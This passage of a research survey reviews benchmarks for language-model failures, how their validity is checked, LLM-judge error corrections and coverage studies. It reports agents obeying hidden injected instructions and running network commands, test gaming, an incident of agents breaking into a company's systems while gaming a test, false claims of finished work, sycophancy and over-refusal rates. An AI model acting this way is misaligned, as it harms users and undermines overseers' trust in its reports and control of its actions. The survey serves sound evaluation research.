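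Small error rates can partly explain why agents fail at plans and long tasks. An agent that meets each of ten independent constraints 90% of the time will meet all ten only 35% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues argue that success on long tasks falls even faster than this, because agents seldom notice and undo an early mistake.

Benchmarks for loops can also miss repeated actions in long tasks. An agent that opens the same file 20 times may describe each attempt in new words, and a program that checks for repeated text would miss the loop.

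Several research groups independently arrived at similar error categories, which is good evidence that these failures recur. The reported rates are much weaker evidence of how often current agents fail, since most come from models released between 2023 and 2025.

### The failures by grade

The table sorts all 19 failure modes into four grades. Fifteen have a benchmark, but only nine have one with scores for models released in 2026.

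| Grade | Failure mode | Benchmark or main evidence | Newest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with scores for 2026 models | Position bias | Mazur's story pairs | GPT-5.4 switched its choice on 66% of pairs (April 2026) |
| | Contradiction | PatternEval | GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning: 0.75% of answers (2026) |
| | Sycophancy | SPINE | GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 65% of false facts by turn 25 (2026) |
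| | Confident false statements | AA-Omniscience | GPT-6 Astra: index of 44 (September 2026 or later) |
| | Failure to say "I don't know" | AA-Omniscience; AbstentionBench for unanswerable questions | Claude Fable 5.1: hallucination rate of about 73%, calculated from its index and accuracy (September 2026 or later) |
| | Refusal of harmless requests | OR-Bench-Hard | Claude Opus 5: 6.2% refused, 17.4% blocked (August 2026) |
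| | Sensitivity to wording | CRTBench | GPT-5.4: 86.6% of families fully correct (2026) |
| | Gaming a test's scoring | *BAITBENCH* | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.1% (August 2026) |
| | False claims of finished work | OverclaimBench | Claude Opus 5: 59.0% of incomplete reviews misleading (September 2026) |
| Benchmark without such scores | Repetition | LoopBench (January 2026) | Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning: 4.4% numerical loops (January 2026) |
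| | Unprompted switching of language | Language Confusion Benchmark | None for 2026 models; Shafique and Marchisio tested 2025 models on other items (August 2026) |
| | Faulty tool calls | ToolScan | Every model made several types of error (2024) |
| | Plans that break constraints | TravelPlanner | About 65% valid plans with an external checker (2024) |
| | Losing track in long agent tasks | LoCoBench-Agent | About 3–5% lower efficiency per 50% increase in length (2025) |
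| | Harmful actions by agents | ToolEmu and InjecAgent | GPT-4 obeyed 24% of hidden instructions (2024) |
| Scattered studies only | Loss of instructions in long conversations | Tests in Kutomanov's review | Fall from 81% to 64% over 20 turns (reviewed in 2026) |
| | Reasoning that hides the basis of an answer | Arcuschin and colleagues | 0.04% to 13.49% of pairs (2025) |
| | Omission of required details | IFScale and *MANTRA* | 68% of 500 required words included (2025) |
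| | Poor coordination between agents | Analysis of more than 200 tasks | 42% of failures from roles or system design (2025) |
| None found | No failure on this list | | |

For language switching, one arXiv search on 4 December 2026 found no Language Confusion Benchmark scores for 2026 frontier models, but such scores may exist elsewhere. The grades for wording, lost instructions, hidden reasons and omission are provisional because they are not based on a dedicated search for benchmarks of these failures. The grades for the five agent failures depend on the July 2026 review by Albayaydh and colleagues, and newer scores may exist.

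### Why some failures have better coverage

None of these studies compares failures by how well benchmarks cover them, so any explanation of why some are covered better than others is an inference from the table. Coverage probably depends partly on whether a failure is easy to check automatically, how much public attention it gets and how much it costs businesses.

A benchmark is easier to build when a simple program can check for the failure. OverclaimBench relies on a program that detects which files an agent opened, but no check that simple exists for what an answer was really based on. Programs can also detect loops and foreign words very easily, yet neither failure has benchmark scores for 2026 models. Sycophancy and contradiction do have such scores, although scoring them often requires an LLM judge.

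Public attention probably helped prompt benchmarks for sycophancy, which became widely known after OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update in 2025. Smyth and colleagues cite a more recent incident as part of their motivation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test.

Some direct evidence suggests that a failure's commercial cost affects whether it gets a benchmark. Jackson and colleagues chose their subject areas partly because those areas account for 44% of US wages. According to Smyth and colleagues, system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI now report on models' false claims of success, presumably because customers pay for agents to finish work. Language switching is worst in languages such as Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, where developers probably earn less.

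Timing may matter as much as any of these. Six of the nine failures in the top grade are there because of benchmarks published in 2026, which were run on the models available at the time. Unless someone reruns those benchmarks on newer models, the scores will soon cover only old ones. AA-Omniscience came out in 2025 but still has current scores because Artificial Analysis keeps testing new models on it.

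## How such benchmarks are validated

Even an up-to-date score is of little use if it reflects something other than the failure the benchmark is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can check a personality test against a direct measurement of personality. Sycophancy poses a similar problem, because researchers can see that a model has given up a correct answer but can only infer that it did so to please the user. No single result can settle whether a score reflects the intended failure, so researchers look for several kinds of evidence.

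### Kinds of evidence

A benchmark has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of a failure. SycEval tests only one of the eight types of sycophancy that Ye and colleagues list, so it has little content validity as a test of sycophancy in general. Content validity depends on the scoring rule as much as on the items. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the LLM judge in their company's ordering agent for food and drink brands. Human reviewers found 30 recurring faults, such as placing an order that the customer had not clearly confirmed. The judge could mark a conversation down only on intent, brand voice or personalization, and half of the faults fitted none of these. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts, but its rubric had no suitable category for them, and it counted 113 against brand voice.

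Reliability is how closely measurements agree when the tester repeats the run, changes the rater or swaps in equivalent items. For example, when Arcuschin and colleagues rechecked contradictory pairs, about a quarter were no longer flagged. A reliable test can still be invalid if, for example, it consistently counts every change of answer as sycophancy.

Convergent validity means that the same models do worst on different tests of the same failure. The rates of cheating on *BAITBENCH* and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* are far apart, but the two would still show convergent validity if the models that cheat more on one also cheat more on the other. Checking this requires running the same models on both.

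Noise weakens such a comparison. In classical test theory, the correlation between two tests is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the tests, from 0 to 1. If two tests measure exactly the same failure but each has a reliability of 0.6, their scores should correlate at only 0.6. The weak correlations between sycophancy tests could therefore come partly from unreliable scores.

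A test has discriminant validity if it does not mainly measure something other than its intended target. For example, a model's score on the sycophancy benchmark *BrokenMath* may partly reflect its mathematical ability. A tester could check this by comparing how the same models rank on *BrokenMath* and on ordinary maths problems. If the two rankings were nearly identical, the benchmark would add little information about sycophancy.

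Finally, a benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict how models later behave outside the test. If the omission benchmark has predictive validity, a model that leaves out more details than another when answering the 200 test requests will also leave out more when writing the invitations and summaries that real users ask for.

### How often builders provide this evidence

The review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of common practice. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. After checking GPT-4o mini against human decisions on 50 papers, they used it to remove clearly irrelevant papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445.

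Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is a minimum for convergent evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Many builders also used convenience sampling, which means choosing items that are easy to obtain. It was the only sampling method in 12.3% of benchmarks and one of several in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths contest that several studies of loops also use. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems contain numbers that are easy to work with, and results on them may not hold for larger numbers.

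The review ends with eight recommendations. Builders should define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors and justify their claim to validity. Measuring only the phenomenon and analysing the errors are especially useful for failure benchmarks. Builders can test secondary skills separately, because if a model cannot produce the required output format even for trivial questions, its low score may have nothing to do with the failure. An error analysis can reveal similar problems afterwards, such as "omissions" that are really faults in the scoring program.

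These percentages may not describe the benchmarks with the newest scores, most of which came out in 2025 or 2026. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of the conferences. Its coding was only moderately reliable, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.524 on 46 papers that two experts read independently.

### Separating a failure from model size

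*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes a statistical way to test what benchmarks measure. The method starts from the fact that larger models do better on almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if they measure unrelated abilities.

Existing methods handle this poorly. Social scientists use latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities, but when applied to language models, the main factor is little more than a proxy for model size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from model size, but the versions Kearns examines ignore measurement error and overfit the particular benchmarks.

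Kearns combines the latent factor and scaling-law models in a structured capabilities model. In it, size influences a language model's capabilities, which influence its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. Kearns fitted all three models to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The combined model did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that reward simplicity, and it did not produce the dominant factor that stood for size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law model did.

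The thesis covers capabilities, but model size can mislead studies of failures in the same way. In Li and colleagues' results, position bias on answer options correlated weakly with position bias on documents, but this correlation depended entirely on the smallest model. A researcher who overlooked this might have concluded that both tests measured one general bias.

Applying the method to failures would take more work because model size does not affect every failure in the same way. Duan and colleagues, for example, found no significant relationship between size and looping. The method also suits open models better, since many developers keep the size of their commercial models secret.

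### Audits of published benchmarks

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, take an approach from engineering. They read the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it, along with 196 measures that reduce the risk. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each problem a severity and a likelihood between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

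risk = severity × likelihood

Likelihood starts at 1 and falls with each precaution. For example, developers might rerun a benchmark until their model does well on it. BenchRisk gives this a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, restricts such runs, which lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points.

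BenchRisk adds up these points in five areas and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, scores 79 for consistency, 31 for comprehensiveness and 0 for longevity, which is how well a benchmark keeps its value over time. Most of the 26 benchmarks score badly on longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the academic norm of publishing data so that others can repeat the work.

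A BenchRisk longevity score of zero means that a benchmark has none of the listed precautions, but the benchmark's own scores may still have been accurate when it was new. BenchRisk's scores are also subjective. When five of the researchers scored the same benchmark separately, they agreed unanimously on only 117 of the 196 measures. AILuminate has the highest average score, 74, and at least one of BenchRisk's creators also helped to create AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues looked for a link between longevity scores and how quickly models improved on a benchmark, but they had too few suitable benchmarks, seven, to draw a conclusion. BenchRisk is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a measure of validity.

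Reading documentation cannot reveal every flaw. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, instead tested the items of six benchmarks designed to check whether a model recognises a dangerous scene. In one item, a user wants camera settings for photographing trains. One of the item's two photographs shows a rail yard from above, and the other shows someone's view from the track.

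In the chat part of MSSBench, the safe photographs came from a standard image collection and the unsafe ones, which were usually larger, came from the web. A rule based only on size, which labels a photograph unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels, gets 82.3% of the 1,200 cases right. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs in which the two images match in size. On these pairs, the rule scored 50%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% and GPT-6 Luna scored 66.5%.

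The audit does not show that the models used image size, because the two best of the small open models tested ranked the scenes almost as well when all the images had the same dimensions. It does show that a score of around 80% on the original items is no evidence that a model understood the scene. The corrected set has only 88 pairs, too few to separate models that are less than about 4.5 points apart.

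HoliSafe, another of the six benchmarks, pairs cases that share an image but differ in the request. One model, given only the requests, rated a randomly chosen unsafe case as riskier than a safe one 91.4% of the time. A high score on HoliSafe may therefore reflect a model's ability to interpret text more than its visual judgement.

Correct labels may poorly predict what a user would see. The researchers had Qwen3.5-2B answer the requests in 150 MSSBench pairs without telling it to assess safety. When asked for a label, the model had rated the dangerous scene as riskier in 92% of the pairs, but its ordinary answers contained a warning for 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones.

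### The LLM judge as a measuring instrument

An LLM judge misses some real failures and wrongly flags some good answers, as a medical test does with sick and healthy patients. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of failures (a sensitivity of 0.90) and wrongly flags 5% of good answers (a specificity of 0.95), and the model under test fails on 2% of prompts. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are failures, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 good answers, for a total of 67 flags. The measured failure rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Almost three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

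The judge's overall agreement with people would hide this problem. The judge classifies 949 of the 1,000 answers correctly, or 94.9%, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags, real failures and false alarms:

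flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge in the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

This judge overstates true failure rates below one in three and understates higher ones. It also makes the failure rates of different models look closer than they are. A second model that fails on 4% of prompts, twice as often as the first, would have a measured rate of 8.4%, only a quarter higher than the first model's 6.7%.

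### Limits of the correction

Testers estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of answers, and when failures are rare, the sample of good answers has to be large. With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled good answers, a corrected failure rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points under Lee and colleagues' formula, however many answers the judge scores. With 1,000 good answers, the margin shrinks to about 1.6 points. Labelling more failures would make almost no difference. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small sample and then labelling more of whichever kind of answer contributes most to the uncertainty.

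The correction can also produce impossible negative estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a classifier that decides whether two reviewers' comments are similar. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, which means a false alarm rate of 3.2%. If it marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the corrected estimate is negative, and the researchers replace it with zero.

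The correction formula fails when the scoring never flags anything. In the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, an automatic gate passed or failed each conversation based only on technical failures and a few fixed checks, not on the judge's quality scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a sensitivity of zero and no false alarms, the formula's denominator is zero, and no correction can recover the true rate.

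Comparing two models adds a further risk, because the judge may assess one more accurately than the other. Suppose that model A fails on 4% of prompts and model B on 2%, but B writes longer answers, and the judge wrongly flags 8% of B's good answers, compared with 5% of A's. The judge flags 8.4% of A's answers and about 9.6% of B's. A tester who corrects both results using the judge's error rates on A gets failure rates of 4% for A and about 5.5% for B, and wrongly concludes that B fails more often.

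Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula and equals 0.85 for the judge in the example. For one of the two judges, Mistral Large, it was 0.382 on Qwen's answers and only 0.094 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.094 magnifies every error more than tenfold. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models, the correction ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. He advises testers to measure the judge's quality separately for each model before reusing a calibration. Another estimator, PPI++, was more stable in his simulations, but it generally needs human labels for every model.

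### When the judge and the record disagree

Some tests of agents avoid the problem because a program can check what the agent did. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) mainly groups test items by the models that fail them, but it also compares an LLM judge's verdicts with a record of the agent's actions. Three models worked through software tasks that ended with a hidden instruction to send data out. The judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and the test environment recorded whether the agent had run any network commands. The table shows the results for three types of attack, with 30 runs per type for Sonnet 4.6 and 90 for each of the other two models.

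| Attack | Model | Success according to the judge | Network command run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 73% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 0% |
| Split into steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 77% | 92% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 98% |
| Both combined | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 13% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 66% | 70% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 58% |

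In the cognitive-load attacks, the gap between the two columns is 73 to 100 percentage points, because the judge counted attacks as successful when the agents had only described the harmful script or written it as a dry run. Saban emphasises this gap, but the opposite error, missing attacks that succeeded, may be more serious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a network command in about 13 of its 60 runs on the other two types of attack, and the judge reported no successes.

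No single correction would fix these results, because the judge's errors vary with both the attack and the model. When a program can record the outcome, as in OverclaimBench's check of which files an agent opened, that record should take precedence over a judge's reading of the transcript. A program can't record flattery this way, so benchmarks for it still depend on judges or people.

### Threats after publication

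A benchmark can lose its validity once it is public, because its items may enter a model's training data (contamination) and the model may then remember the right responses. A model that has memorised the Canberra item might keep its correct answer when challenged, but still abandon a correct answer to an unpublished question about Ottawa.

Bean and colleagues warn that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. They advise benchmark builders to keep some items secret, check whether common training datasets contain the benchmark's source material, and build in tests for contamination. For GSM8K, they also suggest adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people find copies of the benchmark in training data.

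Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without copying any of its items. If they keep choosing the version that scores best, they will gradually select for features that help only on that test. Benchmarks for failures that take several forms are especially vulnerable to this. For example, a model trained to resist scripted objections would get a better sycophancy score even if it flattered users as much as before.

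McGregor and colleagues point out that if a benchmark's judge is public, a developer could also build it into a product and block every answer it would flag. With the judge from the earlier example, this would block 18 of the 20 failures and 49 good answers. The measured failure rate would then be zero, although two failures remained. AILuminate's judge is private for this reason, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or look for errors in the judge.

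Even without any cheating, a benchmark may saturate, meaning that it no longer separates the leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Saturation affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so age only partly explains it. When a benchmark for a failure mode saturates, models may no longer have the failure, or the test items may just no longer provoke it. Over-refusal seems to persist in this way, because models still refuse some of the harder prompts in OR-Bench-Hard.

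Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, but Ulurmak and Kurban caution that claims about this awareness need clearly stated conditions and scoring procedures.

### Do benchmark scores predict failures in real use?

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer papers probably showed that their benchmark predicts results in that setting, because the 31.2% includes those that only described similarities and differences. The figure covers benchmarks of every kind, most of which measure capabilities, so it does not show how often anyone has demonstrated such prediction for a failure benchmark.

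Some systems have passed their tests and then failed in use. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update, and the ordering agent's gate missed all 23 confirmed defects. These individual cases don't show how well scores predict failures across many models.

For a failure benchmark to be useful, the models that fail most often on it should also fail most often with real users, but its failure rate does not have to match the everyday rate.

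To test whether a benchmark for omission predicts how often models omit things in real use, researchers could score ten models on it and have people review a random sample of each model's real conversations. Ten models would give only a rough answer, since an observed correlation of 0.6 between the two failure rates would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. The review would also be slow, because reviewers would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find ten cases of a failure that occurs once in 1,000. Users of different models may ask for different things, so the reviewers would have to compare similar requests. The companies that run the models hold most of these conversations, so outside researchers would need their cooperation.

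## Studies that measure what benchmarks leave out

Researchers look for gaps in benchmarks in two ways. Some list failures or risks and check which ones existing test questions cover, which can reveal only the gaps they thought of. Others collect mistakes that models make, sort them into groups and see whether any group is new, but their collections contain only the failures that some test provoked.

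### Mapping test questions onto a regulator's list

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts how many questions in popular benchmarks test each of the 22 model capabilities and propensities listed in the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act. The Code sets out how developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm can meet the Act's strictest duties. It lists 13 capabilities, such as using software tools, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias, that these developers should evaluate.

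They first read the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks developers use. They left out coding and maths tests, which they considered less relevant to safety, and chose five of the remaining benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and BBQ (social bias). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU.

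Human experts labelled 597 of the questions with every category each one tests. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so Prandi and colleagues used it to label the whole set.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions were labeled "tendency to hallucinate", which covers false or unsupported information presented as fact, and 31.2% were labeled "lack of performance reliability". A question can have several labels, so these shares overlap. The average weights each benchmark equally, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. Prandi and colleagues describe the figures as shares of the questions relevant to the Code, but dividing their published counts by all the questions in each benchmark gives 61.6%.

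Five categories had no questions. Three are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system: evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, and doing AI research on its own. The other two are colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them.

Whether the remaining 17 categories count as covered depends on how many questions are enough.

| Minimum number of questions | Categories that reach it | Share of the 22 categories |
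|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 77% |
| 100 | 12 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 14% |

Prandi and colleagues consider a topic effectively neglected when it has very few questions, such as the 17 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This is sensible because a score based on 17 questions has a very wide margin of error.

### Does a factual question test hallucination?

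MMLU supplies 83% of the questions labelled as tests of hallucination. It is a multiple-choice exam, so a model that doesn't know an answer can only guess. Prandi and colleagues count a wrong guess as a hallucination, although they acknowledge that this confuses ignorance with making things up. AA-Omniscience separates the two better because a model can abstain without losing points.

TruthfulQA more plausibly tests hallucination, because its questions were written to elicit common false beliefs. If only its 738 labelled questions counted as testing hallucination, the average for the six benchmarks would fall from 61.6% to 15.6%. The 61.6% figure mostly reflects how many benchmark questions ask for facts.

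The label for a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways" looks even less reliable. Gemini gave it to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but three-quarters of an exam in expert knowledge is unlikely to test this. Exactly 1,852 questions also received the hallucination label, and 1,855 the reliability label, which suggests that Gemini attached the same set of labels to one question after another. The experts' sample had only 30 questions from this exam, so even a consistent error there would have had little effect on the overall agreement.

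Labelling errors matter less for the five zeros, which depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In the researchers' own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic both report using SecureBio, a biosecurity test that is not among the six benchmarks. The count of 17 weapons questions therefore doesn't show how much these companies test for such risks. The six benchmarks also have only 15 questions on power-seeking, while the 2022 collection by Perez and colleagues has a whole category for it.

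Prandi and colleagues chose the six benchmarks to examine the evidence that developers commonly publish. They know that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo. A regulator can conclude from the study's results that good scores on the six are no evidence that a developer has assessed the risk of losing control, but not that nobody has built a test for it.

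### Counting cells in a security audit

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to benchmarks for attacks on language models. Attacks are a different subject from failure modes, but the audit shows how a coverage percentage depends on how researchers calculate it.

The researchers used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 types, including 106 they added themselves because no paper in the collection mentioned them. They then drew a grid with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the kind of defence the attack gets around. They read the documentation of three major benchmarks and marked which of the 24 cells each one tests.

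Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or four (17%) without the two they cover only in part. Three more benchmarks covered no additional cells.

These percentages give every cell the same weight, whether it contains one type of attack or 125. When Iyer and colleagues weighted the cells by the number of attack types in each, coverage rose to about 80%, because the benchmarks test the areas that researchers have studied most. They reject this weighting because they consider research interest a poor measure of danger. The objection is fair, but equal weights don't measure danger either.

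Five cells contain no attack types, even though the list was drawn from 932 papers and two of the benchmarks already test one of these cells.

### Sorting the mistakes that models have made

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers that existing benchmarks had marked wrong. Its method, ErrorMap, gives a language model each wrong answer together with the question, the reference answer and correct answers from other models, where these exist. The model lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against the list and writes a short label for the first major error. With further prompts, a model merges similar labels into categories and assigns each error to one of them.

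This method produced the ErrorAtlas catalogue from the results of 83 models on 35 datasets. The researchers sampled about 10% of each model's failures, roughly 7,000 in all, and obtained 17 categories. Faulty logical reasoning was the most common, followed by leaving out a required element. On three difficult tests of reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were more technical, such as miscounting or missing elements.

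The researchers found that 95.2% of the errors fitted a category in the catalogue, but they had built the categories from these same errors. They also gave a second language model each error with its assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. A random alternative is often easy to reject, whereas choosing between "missing required element" and "incomplete reasoning" is much harder. Beesetty's study of maths errors showed how much such overlaps can affect the counts. A comparison with human work is more convincing. ErrorMap's distribution of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was similar to the one people had already produced by sorting them.

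None of the 17 categories is repetition, position bias, contradiction or sycophancy. Some of these are hard to find in a set of ordinary wrong answers, since position bias appears only when a tester reorders the input and sycophancy only when there is a user to agree with. ErrorMap can find unlisted failures in existing results, but not failures that the original tests couldn't have triggered.

Saban's program FailureScope groups questions mainly by which models fail them, regardless of the cause. If models A and B fail a chemistry question and a programming question, while C and D fail a history question, FailureScope would put the chemistry and programming questions together. Saban collected 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and results from 18 models, then kept the 1,253 questions that at least one leading model had failed. The program also gave a small weight to each question's wording.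 It formed 25 groups, about 87% of which mixed questions from different benchmarks.

To test whether the groups could be due to chance, Saban shuffled each model's results among the questions 1,000 times. The shuffled results never fitted the groups as well as the real results did. This is weak evidence against chance, because the program had formed the groups to fit the real results and, to save computation, Saban did not form new groups after each shuffle. Groups found in random data would probably pass the same test.

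In a more persuasive check, Saban left out one model at a time, formed groups from the remaining 17, and predicted which groups the missing model would often fail. Predictions based on the most similar model scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. The groups therefore contain information about models that weren't used to form them. However, 55% of the results were missing, so Saban filled them in with each model's average, and the predictions were less reliable for the models with the most gaps.

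Even when the same models fail two tasks, the failures may have different causes. When Saban applied the method to conversations with five models, the largest group contained 162 tasks that all five failed. These tasks have practically identical pass/fail records, so the method has almost no information to divide them further.

### Searching for new mistakes

ProbeLLM, built by Huang and colleagues, writes new questions without relying on mistakes that a benchmark has already recorded. It starts from benchmark questions, then alternates between writing a question on a topic unlike those it has tried and writing a close variant of an earlier question, for example by changing a name. It can search the web or run code to establish the right answer.

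To decide which earlier question to build on, the program calculates a priority for each:

priority = failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of new questions the program has developed from a question, and the failure rate is the share of them the tested model got wrong. N is the same count for the question one level up in the search, and β sets how much extra priority goes to questions the program has seldom tried. Suppose N is 23 and β is 0.5. A question has a priority of 0.70 if the model got 10 of its 20 new questions wrong, and 0.84 if the model got one of three wrong. The program picks the second question, despite its lower failure rate, because three attempts are too few to judge it.

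Once the program has collected enough failures, a language model describes each error, and a clustering program groups failures whose questions and errors are similar. A language model then writes a description of each group. This model is also given similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, to keep the description from being too broad. For example, if the tested model failed only on dates before 1582, its correct answers about later dates would show that "errors with dates" was too general.

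Huang and colleagues found far more groups this way than in the failures from ordinary benchmarks. They found 19 groups instead of four for Llama-3.1-8B, and 11 instead of two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they pooled the failures from both sources and regrouped them, only a small fraction of the groups contained failures from both. They conclude that ProbeLLM reveals many failure modes that fixed benchmarks miss.

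The group counts probably exaggerate the difference. For Llama, both sources contributed about 240 grouped failures, but the groups from ordinary benchmarks averaged 60 failures each and those from ProbeLLM about 13. A program that writes close variants of a failed question will produce small, tight groups, and several of them could be narrow versions of one broader failure. Depending on the model, 32% to 51% of the failures also fitted no group and were counted as noise. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers found the questions sound and the groups coherent, which supports the individual findings more than the totals.

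Anthropic's tool Petri searches for unwanted behaviour in conversations, where there may be no correct answer to check against. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how an audit works. An auditor model receives a short instruction about what to investigate, creates a suitable situation and exchanges messages with the tested model over several turns. It can normally return to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts, and people can read the most worrying ones. Gupta and colleagues' tool Bloom measures how often one named behaviour occurs, while Petri is better suited to finding behaviours worth measuring this way.

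Petri still relies partly on lists. Version 2.0 came with 181 starting instructions, and the judge scores transcripts on 38 dimensions by default. The auditor may provoke behavior that fits none of these dimensions, but a person reading the transcript would then have to notice it.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examined whether Petri's scores are fit for comparing models. The "concerning" score passed all the checks. It separated the compared models almost perfectly, depended mainly on the model under test rather than on the auditor or judge, and stabilised within ten runs. Some other dimensions failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or because the behaviour never appeared. The paper also cites a finding by Petri's developers that absolute scores change with the mix of starting instructions, but comparisons between models remain informative.

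An audit that finds no problems is weaker evidence than one that finds some. A transcript can prove that a behaviour occurs, but an auditor may miss a behaviour that it lacks the skill to provoke. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that the behaviour an auditor provokes can depend on the background material the auditor receives.

### Looking for gaps inside a model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from a model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a program trained to break this activity down into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. An automated method labels each feature. The set for Llama 3.1 8B has more than 45,000 features.

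The researchers ran the questions from ten benchmarks through the model and recorded how strongly each feature responded. They calculated a feature's coverage in a benchmark as

coverage = response of this feature / average response of all features

A feature with a value of 1 has average coverage, and one with a value of 0 never responded. The values were then averaged over the ten benchmarks, which test factual accuracy, maths, reasoning, ethics and bias. By this measure, 314 features were missing from the whole collection, including one labelled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". That gap would matter for agents, which often make up values they haven't been given.

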